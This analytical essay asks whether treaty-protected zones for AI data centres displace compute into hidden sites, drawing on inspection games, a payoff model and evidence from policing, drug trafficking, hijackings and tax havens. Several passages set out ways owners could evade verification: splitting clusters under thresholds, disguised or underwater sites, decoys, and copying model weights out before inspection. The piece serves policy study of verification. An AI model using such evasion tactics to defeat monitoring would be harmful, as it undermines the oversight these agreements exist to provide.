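# Whether protected zones for high-value assets displace them into less monitored locations

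## What protected zones are, and what counts as displacement

A protected zone is a place or class of assets that one party to a rivalry has promised not to attack, not to inspect, or both. Governments have made such promises about nuclear sites, and researchers have begun to propose similar arrangements for the large data centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If two rival states agree to spare every AI data centre on a shared register, does the most dangerous work stay in the registered buildings or move to an unregistered one?

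Moving assets to an unregistered building is a form of displacement. Criminologists use the term for offenders moving elsewhere when police concentrate on one street, and they have studied for decades how often this happens. Displacement could make an AI agreement fail even if it worked at every registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international rules on AI and concluded that inspectors who cannot find hidden facilities end up monitoring only what owners choose to show them.

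### Compute, data centres and model weights

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips working together for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold for "large-scale" use at roughly that level. The chips sit in AI data centres, which are buildings or whole campuses with enough electricity, cooling and cabling to run them all at once.

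Whether an owner can hide an AI project depends heavily on how large the project has to be. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the independent research group Epoch AI, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that 99 sites have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Much smaller projects are also possible. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, and that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

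Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, since an attacker can stop a whole cluster by disabling its cooling or its transformers. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026. Data centres hold software, training data and model weights as well as chips.

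Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An owner can relocate weights by copying the file, which leaves the original where inspectors last saw it, whereas relocating chips requires shipping machines and finding power for them somewhere else. Baker and colleagues build their verification scheme around chips partly because stored data and algorithms have a much smaller physical footprint. The chips, the weights and the computing work can move separately, so one can be relocated while the others stay in place.

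### Three kinds of protection

Some zones are protected only from attack. India and Pakistan, for example, have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but the agreement gives neither country the right to inspect the other's.

Other zones are exempt from inspection. The AI proposals contain these too, usually as a small-quantity exemption, which frees holdings below a set size from reporting or inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the proposals, its monitoring begins at 16 H100 chips. Owners with fewer chips are not inspected, but they have no agreement with anyone about attack.

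A safe harbour is exempt from attack for as long as its owner meets the condition of inspection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes close to this idea. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and argues that the threat of sabotage gives them the leverage to demand inspections. Inspectors could then tell destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and those data centres would be spared. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. But this is a proposal about how deterrence might work, and it contains no binding promise to spare anyone.

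The kind of protection affects where assets are likely to move. If a zone is safe from attack and closed to inspectors, an owner has a reason to bring forbidden work into it. In a safe harbour, which is open to inspectors, that work could be discovered, so the owner has a reason to take it elsewhere. People who disagree about whether "sanctuaries" encourage cheating may be thinking of different zones, one closed and the other inspected.

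### How owners can respond

An owner who learns of a new zone has more choices than staying or hiding.

| Response | What the owner does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Moves the asset or work to an undeclared site | A registered site doing permitted work |
| Coming into the open | Declares an asset that was hidden before | A new entry on the register |
| No change | Leaves everything where it was | The same sites as before |
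| Sheltering | Moves forbidden or military work into the zone | A busier registered site, or nothing unusual |
| Split response | Keeps part in the zone and part outside | A registered site doing permitted work |

The right-hand column is the difficult one because an outside observer may be unable to tell a displaced project from a split one, or either from honest compliance.

Supporters of protected zones hope that owners will bring their assets into the open. Doing so is risky for the owner, because a register of protected sites shows where the assets are. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use declarations to choose military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nonetheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger.

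Detecting sheltering and detecting displacement require different checks. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into checking that owners have accounted for all the use of their known clusters and checking that no unknown clusters exist. An inspector with full access to a registered building can make progress on detecting sheltering but, however thorough, learns much less about a building elsewhere in the country. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, existing proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones.

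In the split response, an owner exploits the gap between these two searches. Suppose an agreement forbids certain work on more than 10,000 chips. An owner diverts 6,000 chips inside a registered data centre and runs another 6,000 at a hidden one. Each part is under the limit, but together they exceed it if the owner can make them work on the same project. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, which sets the threshold for each search at half the overall limit. With a threshold of 5,000, both parts of this project would count as violations. However, inspectors must then look for smaller diversions and smaller hidden sites, which are harder to find.

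### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement has a settled definition in policing. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police departments, defines it as the movement of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort. Not all of these categories fit data centres well, so for valuable or dangerous assets it is more useful to ask about changes in place, time, form and legal category.

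The familiar kind of displacement is by place, where the owner moves chips from a declared site to an undeclared one. Displacement by time is easier to overlook. A developer might rush to finish a training run before the baseline date, when an agreement starts counting, or delay the run until the inspectors have left.

A change of form alters the asset itself. One large cluster might become many small ones, or specialised AI chips might give way to ordinary graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect progress in hardware and training methods to make both easier. Place and form can also change together. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could evade an agreement by running 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable but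 repairs were a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians cannot reach a fault in a current underwater capsule until a vessel has hauled it up. A rich state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency might accept the cost and delay, but Teague and colleagues think it would be more likely to choose underground sites, or sites on land disguised as other industry.

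In displacement by legal category, the owner leaves the chips where they are and changes how they are classified. For example, the owner can relabel a military project as a commercial service, or split a holding of 40 chips into four holdings of ten, each with its own nominal owner and each too small to report.

Guerette distinguishes displacement from replacement, in which a newcomer takes up an opportunity that someone else has lost. A state outside an agreement that builds its own large cluster may defeat the agreement's purpose, but no member has displaced anything. Guerette also distinguishes benign from malign displacement. In Guerette's benign example, police prevent 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another, so the town still has 50 fewer crimes. A developer who gives up a gigawatt campus for a cramped hidden site with constant breakdowns may likewise end up with a slower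 and weaker project. The displacement would be malign if the hidden project were just as capable and its staff had also dropped the safety precautions that inspectors used to insist on. Showing that displacement occurred therefore does not settle whether a protected zone did harm.

Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, occurs when a measure in one place also reduces the activity nearby or in a related form. Guerette attributes it to deterrence, when offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends, and to discouragement, when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI, though it has not been observed. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that protect and reward employees who report violations, which would cover hidden clusters as well as declared ones. A government that does not know which of its engineers might report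 a secret project could drop it even if no inspector was close to finding it.

### Why displacement is hard to measure

In principle, the quantity to measure is the amount of hidden compute that exists with the protected zone, minus the amount that would have existed without it. Nobody can observe either amount directly.

Guerette warns that studies may undercount displacement because it may be undetectable when offenders move to jurisdictions that supply no data, or switch to offences that victims seldom report. Owners of secret data centres are trying to produce the same effect. But a chip that analysts have failed to locate is not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's figures, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips are traceable to an owning company. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller firms with nothing to hide, and Koopmanschap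 and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner, since they put the share in facilities that Epoch had identified at 15%. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. The two shares may not be directly comparable, but Epoch had been expanding its research, and a wider search raises the located share even if no owner has changed anything. If a treaty had come into force in between, it might have been wrongly credited with the increase.

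It is even harder to establish what would have happened without the zone. Suppose that inspectors find 20,000 unregistered chips one year after an agreement begins. If the owner had been hiding 30,000 before the agreement, 10,000 may have come into the open, but if the owner had been hiding none, the find looks like large-scale displacement. Owners may also have several motives for choosing a location. They might build a data centre in the Gulf to escape inspectors at home, or for the cheap energy, permissive rules and local capital that Brookings lists among the region's attractions.

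Police researchers can partly test for displacement by comparing the targeted streets with a surrounding area where crime might have moved, and with a similar area elsewhere that received no extra policing. This method depends on having many streets to study and on displaced crime staying fairly close to where it began, as Guerette expects. It is harder to apply to AI because there are only a handful of governments to study and no unaffected group to serve as a control, and because a hidden computing cluster could be under a mountain a thousand miles from the protected zone.

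There is little direct evidence about AI. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed are proposals, so they provide no record of how owners react. Baker and colleagues call the methods for verifying such rules nascent. On deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten say only that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, and they call the whole subject under-investigated. Much of the case for or against protected zones therefore has to rest on comparison with policing, smuggling, tax havens and arms control, where people have had longer to respond to rules that apply only in some places. These comparisons need some care because motivation affects displacement. Guerette expects casual offenders to give up when an easy opportunity closes and highly motivated ones to look for another, and a government that believes its security depends on advanced AI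 is unlikely to behave like a casual offender.

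## How an owner chooses between a protected site and a hidden one

Some owners fall between casual offenders and governments that will accept almost any sacrifice, and their choice depends on the terms they face. A small invented model helps show which terms matter most. Its round numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

### A model with one owner and one asset

An owner has an asset, such as a large computing cluster, and can run it openly or in secret.

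| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the asset is worth to the owner | 100 |
| k | Share of V that the owner spends on hiding it | 0.3 |
| p | Probability that rivals find a hidden site, so that the owner loses the asset | 0.4 |
| g | Extra value of using the asset for forbidden work | varies |
| m | What inspection costs the owner, in money and lost privacy | 10 |
| a | Probability that rivals attack an open or declared site | 0.8 with no zone, 0.05 in a zone |
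| L | What the owner loses in an attack | 100 |

Hiding costs the owner 30, and the risk of discovery costs another 40 on average, so the hidden site yields 100 − 30 − 40 + g, or 30 + g. The owner keeps g even after discovery, assuming the forbidden work has already produced its gain by then.

With no zone, an open site yields 100 − 80 + g, or 20 + g, so the owner chooses the hidden site. Both sites' payoffs include g, so it doesn't affect the choice, and even an owner who plans no forbidden work would hide.

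If rivals now offer an inspected zone, the declared site yields 100 − 10 − 5, or 85, with no g because inspectors rule it out. Hiding is better only if 30 + g is more than 85, so g must exceed 55. An owner with g = 20 declares the site and gets 85 instead of 50, while an owner with g = 60 stays hidden and gets 90. If rivals get better at searching and p rises to 0.5, the second owner's hidden site yields 80, so this owner declares as well.

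A zone without inspection yields the owner 95 + g, which is 65 more than hiding yields, whatever the value of g. The owner therefore moves forbidden work into the zone along with everything else, so the zone shelters that work.

| Situation | Open or declared site | Hidden site | Owner with g = 20 | Owner with g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 20 + g | 30 + g | Hides | Hides |
| Inspected zone, p = 0.4 | 85 | 30 + g | Declares | Hides |
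| Inspected zone, p = 0.5 | 85 | 20 + g | Declares | Declares |
| Zone without inspection | 95 + g | 30 + g | Moves in, free to do forbidden work | Moves in, free to do forbidden work |

Protection gives owners a reason to move assets into a zone, while inspection gives them a reason to keep forbidden work out of it. The balance depends on how likely detection is outside the zone. In general, an owner will hide an asset rather than place it in an inspected zone if g is greater than (k + p)V − m − aL. Negotiators can lower m by making inspection less of a burden and lower a by making the promise not to attack more reliable, but neither can fall below zero. When both are zero, the threshold is 70, so an owner with g = 80 would hide the asset even if the zone were perfectly safe and inspection were no burden. That owner would choose the zone only if hiding cost more or discovery were more likely.

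The owner with g = 60 was hiding before the zone existed, so the zone failed to attract the asset but did not displace it. Displacement requires an owner who started in the open, which in this model happens whenever a is below 0.7. An owner with g = 60 who faces only a 10% risk of attack gets 150 from the open site and 90 from the hidden one. If an agreement then requires every known site to accept inspection, the owner gets 85 by complying and 90 by hiding, and so moves to the hidden site. Inspected zones are therefore more likely to displace forbidden work if owners used to feel safe, whereas owners who felt threatened are more likely to bring their assets into the open.

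### How likely discovery has to be

Game theorists have studied decisions like this since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to deter someone who might gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course alone, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a hypothetical fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €6 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 10% would travel without paying.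 In Munich, the checks brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

The parties to an arms control treaty want full compliance, whereas a transport company can tolerate some fare-dodging. In Avenhaus's treaty game, a state that complies scores zero, one that cheats undetected gains d, and one that inspectors catch loses b. The state complies if its chance of being caught cheating is above d/(b + d).

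For the owner with g = 60, hiding yields 45 more than the 85 from declaring if nobody finds the site, and 55 less if somebody does. By this formula, the chance of discovery must exceed 45/(45 + 55), or 45%, to deter hiding. Deterrence does not require near-certain detection, even for an owner who values the forbidden work at more than half the worth of the whole cluster.

False alarms harm honest states, which reduces the reward for honesty, and they make verification less attractive to the inspector. Avenhaus finds that if the inspector remains free not to verify, the state cheats some of the time in equilibrium, and more often when false alarms are more common or do the inspector more harm. The state complies if the inspector credibly announces in advance how sensitive the checks will be, accepting a certain rate of false alarms. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995), a survey of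 the field, calls this leadership. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, obtained a similar result for inspections spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. A treaty with a fixed quota of inspections may therefore deter less once inspectors have used up the quota.

The search for an undeclared cluster is more open-ended than the inspections Avenhaus describes, in which inspectors know which passengers or which facility to check. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite and infrared images, records from data centre suppliers and inspections of suspect sites, but the chance that these methods will find a cluster is much harder to estimate than a passenger's chance of meeting a ticket inspector.

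Discovery must also come early enough to matter. In another of Avenhaus's games, the cheater gains more the longer detection takes, and extra inspections during the year shorten that time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applied the idea of a time limit to a pause in AI development by two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. Both stop advancing their most capable systems, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can progress, and the less time the other has to respond.

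In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. This leaves less time to respond to cheating, so more monitoring is needed to deter it. After 18.9 months, the time to respond drops below 6.89 months, and monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast, but they show why p should count only discoveries that leave rivals time to act. Under that definition, p can fall during a long agreement even if inspectors remain just as good at finding sites.

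### Cheats who do not want to be caught

In cryptography, a covert adversary is someone who will break the rules but wants to avoid being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies such adversaries among people who want to compute something together without revealing their private data to one another. Earlier work usually assumed either that participants followed the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or that they might do anything at all. A covert adversary falls between these. Aumann and Lindell had in mind businesses and governments that would be badly embarrassed by exposure and that weigh this risk against the benefits of cheating.

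Their definition of security allows some cheating to succeed, but it guarantees that honest participants catch a cheat with a probability of at least ε, the deterrence factor, times the probability that the cheating succeeds. One of their protocols works much like a random inspection. One participant sends several encrypted versions of the same computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. With three versions, and each piece of input data split into three parts, ε is 0.5. With ten of each, it is about 0.9. Allowing some risk of successful cheating makes these protocols much more efficient, for all but small computations, than those then available against participants who might do anything.

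This is somewhat encouraging for inspectors, who do not have to make hidden sites impossible. But Aumann and Lindell can prove the value of ε from the design of the protocol, and no such proof exists for the chance of finding a building. Some governments may also not be covert adversaries. If a government would rather be exposed than fall behind in AI, its g may be so large that no realistic p deters it.

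The choice also depends on whether an owner who is caught cheating keeps the proceeds. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. They compare the looser version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. The model of the hidden site resembles the looser version, because the owner keeps g after discovery. If discovery wiped out g as well, hiding would yield 30 + 0.6g, and the threshold for hiding from an inspected zone would rise from 55 to about 92. Rivals who could undo the benefits of forbidden work would therefore deter hiding far more than by raising p from 0.4 to 0.5. But this may be difficult with AI, since an owner can copy an AI model's weights out of the building before anyone arrives.

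### When attackers change targets

The model treats the risk of attack on a declared site as fixed, but real attackers compare targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a report on defence against terrorism, describes a defender who divides resources between two assets and an attacker who sees the defences and then strikes one asset. The defender is unsure how much the attacker values each asset and cannot make either one completely safe. The attacker chooses the asset with the higher expected payoff, which is its value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success.

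Suppose an attacker values two assets at 10 and 8 and has an even chance of success against each. The expected payoffs are 5 and 4, so the attacker strikes the first. If new defences cut the chance of success there to 30%, its expected payoff falls to 3 and the attacker turns to the second. An asset can therefore be too secure if guarding it deflects the attack onto something that matters more to the defender. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the journal version of the model, reports that a defender sometimes prefers to leave a location more vulnerable even when reducing the risk there would cost nothing.

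A state that promises to spare declared data centres could redirect its spies and saboteurs in the same way, sending them to look for undeclared ones. That would raise p and make the zone more attractive to join. But crowding could make the zone less safe. Bier reports an argument by Keohane and Zeckhauser that when a government makes a city safer, more people move there and the city becomes a more tempting target. In the extreme case, everyone ends up as badly off as before. If enough clusters gathered in an inspected zone to raise a to 0.4, the declared site would yield 50, no better than hiding for an owner with g = 20.

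Bier also finds that defending a large number of similar targets one by one is not worth the cost, because each is unlikely to be attacked but still costs just as much to guard. It may be more effective to make attacks harder in general. In Powell's (2007) *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, the defender can spend money either on single sites or on borders, intelligence and counter-terrorism operations, which protect every site if they succeed. An AI agreement involves a similar choice, since another inspector at a registered building affects one owner, while a better way of finding hidden clusters raises p for all owners.

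In Bier's model, separate defenders spend more in total than a single defender would, because each benefits when an attack moves to someone else's asset. Countries that search only their own territory could make a related mistake by counting a hidden cluster's departure as a success when it has only moved to a neighbouring country.

Protection can also reveal information about a site. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considered a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who does not. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the damage from an attack but may also reveal the weakness. When weaker sites are no easier to protect, Powell finds that the defender allocates resources the same way regardless of how vulnerable the sites are. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) interpret this as a form of secrecy. Owners could face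 a similar problem with a register of protected sites, because listing only their most important clusters would show rivals which ones matter most. They may therefore prefer to register everything or nothing.

### Where real owners depart from the model

Real owners can hide part of an asset and declare the rest. Suppose the forbidden work needs only a tenth of the cluster. The owner declares the other nine-tenths, which yield 76.5, and hides the tenth, which yields 3 + g. Splitting the cluster yields more than declaring all of it whenever g exceeds 5.5, whereas hiding all of it does so only when g exceeds 55. The owner with g = 20, who declared everything in the simple model, would now cheat by hiding a tenth and get 99.5. Even certain discovery would not prevent this, because the hidden tenth would still yield 17, twice the 8.5 it would earn in the zone.

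Discovery of the hidden part deters a split only if it also puts the declared part at risk, as it would in a safe harbour. If discovery of the hidden tenth raised the risk of attack on the rest to 0.8 again, a 40% chance of discovery would lower the owner's total by another 27, to 72.5, which is below the 85 for full compliance. But the threat has to be believable, and rivals might hesitate to abandon an entire agreement over a tenth of one cluster.

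Owners also act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An owner with g = 60 who puts p at 0.3 will hide, even if it is really 0.5. Inspectors with a secret way of finding clusters would catch this owner but would not have deterred the attempt. For the same reason, Bier's defender usually does better by announcing defences than by concealing them. Bier allows for exceptions, such as keeping secret which flights carry air marshals when there are too few for every flight. Inspectors might likewise announce that they search but conceal where and how. Bier also mentions that defenders of computer networks set up worthless decoys for hackers to attack. The owner of a hidden cluster could also use decoys to waste the inspectors' time.

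Some owners want secrecy for reasons other than cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security. In the model, this danger is part of m, the burden of inspection on the owner. If m exceeded 65, even an owner with no forbidden work would prefer to hide, so a hidden site would not be proof of cheating. Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not this danger, so it may overstate how long an agreement can last. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Coe and Vaynman to argue that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it suggests that an agreement limited to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could work without an ideal balance between transparency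 and security.

Finally, protection may save the owner money. Suppose a zone lets an owner stop spending 20 on air defences and reinforced buildings. At the model's assumed rate, 20 is enough to conceal a second cluster worth about 67. But the saving changes the decision only if the owner was short of money, because an owner with ample funds would already have built any hidden site worth building. Bier similarly distinguishes defenders with a fixed budget, who can protect one asset better only by protecting the other less, from defenders who can spend more if it is worthwhile. Some AI developers may be short of chips or electricity instead, and a promise not to attack the declared site doesn't provide more of either.

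## Evidence from policing, drug routes, hijackings and bank deposits

In the owner's choice model, displacement depends on what the owner would gain and lose by moving. Researchers have measured how people respond when police, soldiers, airport guards or tax authorities watch some places more closely than others. These measures resemble the inspection half of a safe harbour because they make forbidden activity riskier in one place, but they offer nothing like the promise not to attack, since a burglar gets no reward for staying on a patrolled street. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether inspection drives forbidden activity away than on whether protection attracts owners.

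### Hot-spot policing

Hot-spot policing sends extra patrols, or officers working on a particular local problem, to the street corners and addresses with the most crime. Critics have long objected that offenders will move to places without the extra police. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) examined this objection in a systematic review of 65 studies, 51 of them from the United States. The studies contained 78 tests, each comparing hot spots that received the programme with places that received routine policing. Researchers assigned places to the two groups at random in 27 of the studies. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised studies.

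Only 46 of the 78 tests looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Researchers usually checked a small surrounding area, such as a band 50 metres wide in Peterborough, England, or two blocks wide in several American cities. Overall, crime in these bands was more likely to fall than to rise. Braga and Weisburd (2020) likewise report that hot-spot programmes did not push crime into the surrounding areas, which often improved unexpectedly.

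Studies that check for displacement only within two blocks of a policed area miss crimes by offenders who travel across town. A few of the studies in the review searched more widely. In Washington, DC, researchers tracked both a group of repeat offenders and the surrounding streets, and found little sign that either the crimes or the offenders had moved. In St Louis, where police were trying to reduce gun violence, researchers checked whether assaults without guns had increased instead, and found no displacement of any kind.

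The largest challenge to this consensus is an experiment in Bogotá, reported by Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*. They worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of roughly doubled patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither. According to Braga and colleagues, who summarised the results as of 2019, patrols alone produced no statistically significant fall in total crime. Property crime within 250 metres of the patrolled streets increased by more than it fell on the streets themselves. The results for violent crime were mixed. In their final version, Blattman and colleagues report suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city.

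In an experiment on this scale, crime can move into the comparison group and make the patrols look more effective than they are. Suppose two streets have 10 thefts a month each, and police start patrolling one of them. If two thefts move to the other street, the patrolled street has 8 and the other has 12. A researcher who compares them will conclude that the patrols prevented four thefts, although the total is still 20. In Bogotá, many of the streets without extra patrols were close to streets that had them, so Blattman and colleagues analyzed nearby streets separately from more distant ones to estimate displacement.

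Blattman and colleagues suggest that police may find it easier to deter crimes of passion than crimes of calculation. A thief wants money or a phone, and people on the next street carry those too. A fight outside a bar depends on particular people meeting at a particular moment, so if an officer prevents it, it may never happen. Some of the American results in Braga and colleagues' review fit this explanation. In Newark, New Jersey, a police operation reduced overall violence by 30% relative to a control zone, and shootings and aggravated assaults also fell in the surrounding block. But robbery moved to nearby streets and to the hours when the operation was not running. Police usually classify robbery as a violent crime, but robbers want money, so motive predicts displacement better than legal category does.

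There are exceptions in both directions. When police in Mesa, Arizona, patrolled routes with many car thefts, the crimes that appeared to move nearby were disorder and offences against people. In Philadelphia, uniformed patrols reduced property crime by 31%, and the benefit extended into the eight hours after each shift. The evidence on property crime is also thinner because researchers in Jersey City, who designed a study to look for displacement at three sites, dropped the burglary site after police had done too little there. That left one site for drugs and one for prostitution.

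### Drug routes

Drug traffickers have stronger reasons to move than most street offenders, because they lose their income if the shipments stop. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used close mayoral elections to study how they respond to a crackdown. Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) led the national campaign against the traffickers, and its mayors were more likely to support the campaign. Dell compared towns where the PAN candidate barely won with towns where the PAN candidate barely lost, since these should otherwise be similar. Drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories, apparently because rival gangs tried to seize territory from traffickers whom the crackdown had weakened.

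Dell then built a model of the road network to find out where the drugs went. In the model, traffickers take the cheapest route to the United States, and a narrow PAN victory in a town makes it more expensive to pass through. The model recalculates the routes after each such victory to predict which other towns will see new traffic. When it predicted a new route through a town, the value of the drugs that authorities seized there rose by nearly a fifth. Violence also increased along the alternative routes.

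Seizures are an imperfect measure of traffic because they also depend on how hard the local police look. However, Dell's predictions came from elections in other towns, so a change in local policing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. This makes the study some of the best evidence that enforcement in one place moves an illegal trade to another.

The United States has tried for more than four decades to intercept cocaine passing through Central America. The area that traffickers use grew from about 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017, according to *Research shows cocaine trafficking adapts to law enforcement efforts* (ASU News, 2019). Analysts call the spread of routes into new areas the balloon effect, and their break-up into many smaller routes the cockroach effect. Critics of interdiction blame it for both, and point out that it has not raised retail prices. If they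 are right, the shift to longer routes has not been benign displacement.

Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Cocaine Traffickers and Counterdrug Interdiction Forces as a Complex Adaptive System*, tested this criticism with NarcoLogic, an agent-based model in which simulated individuals or groups follow decision rules and respond to one another. Interdiction forces seize shipments, traffickers change their routes and means of transport, and the forces then adjust to the new routes. The simulation produced realistic patterns of trafficking across space and time. The researchers conclude that the spread of trafficking is a natural consequence of interdiction and would occur even if the forces did their job well.

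A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern. If simulated traffickers who are only trying to protect their profits spread out much as real ones have in Central America, the spread can be explained without assuming that the interdiction forces were incompetent. Researchers can also run the model with different drug policies, which no government would try across a whole region as an experiment.

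But a simulation cannot show that its mechanism caused the real pattern. Rising cocaine production or quarrels between gangs might have produced a similar map. ASU News notes that nobody has mapped the actual routes, and Magliocca and colleagues describe the available data as biased, unreliable or incomplete. They used the same authoritative data source to set the model's parameters and to check its output, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of independent data would be. Dell could compare towns where the crackdown intensified with similar towns where it did not, but Central America has no such comparison group. The size of the displacement there therefore remains uncertain, even if its direction is fairly clear.

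### Hijackings

Airport metal detectors displaced terrorism from hijackings to other forms of attack. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and many other countries soon did the same. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, counted several types of international terrorist attack in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how each type changed after a new security measure, allowing for the influence of earlier attacks of the same and other types. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying US embassies had a similar long-run result. Fewer attackers seized buildings and held the occupants hostage, but assassinations increased.

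A group that wants publicity, a ransom or the release of prisoners can switch from aircraft to other places to take hostages, as Bier's model of attackers predicts. Many hijackers before 1973 had no such substitute because they simply wanted to fly to Cuba.

Screening spread too quickly to leave a good comparison group of unprotected airports, so Enders and Sandler compared the years after 1973 with the years before. Other changes in terrorism during the 1970s could explain some of the shift. The number of attacks is also an incomplete measure of safety, since a hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers while an assassin usually kills one or two people.

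### Bank deposits after the 2009 treaties

Tax havens offer a closer comparison with an arms control agreement, because governments negotiated rules that covered only some jurisdictions. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies told each haven to sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information or face sanctions. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though a complete network would have needed about 11,000. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens and did nothing to help foreign tax authorities.

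Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, used confidential statistics on deposits in 13 major havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks each quarter. They compared country-haven pairs that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, and found that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. They also repeated the analysis for deposits that banks hold with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. Those deposits did not change, so a general decline in the havens that signed treaties is an unlikely explanation.

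Depositors moved little of the money back to their home countries. Each additional treaty that a country such as France signed increased French deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with France, but had no such effect in havens that did. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but their distribution changed. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. However, when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that might have changed in each country and each haven from year to year, they still found a fall in deposits after a treaty but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

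Most tax evaders seem to have left their deposits where they were. Tax Research UK's blog post *And yet more evidence of the OECD's failure to stop tax abuse* (2012) quotes an early summary of the research, according to which most evaders did not respond to the treaties and a minority moved their deposits to havens the treaties did not cover. In an October 2012 version, Johannesen and Zucman still thought the majority had probably not moved their deposits. By 2014 they presented this as one of several possible readings of the data.

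Their reasoning depends on how much of the money belonged to evaders. If evaders owned half of all deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, an 11% fall in the total means that about 22% of the evaders' money moved. If they owned only a fifth, more than half of it moved. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2021), in *Automatic for the (tax) people*, later used figures for households alone and found that they held around 35% of deposits in eight havens in the mid-2010s. If evaders held the same share in the earlier period, about 31% of their money would have moved, which is still a minority.

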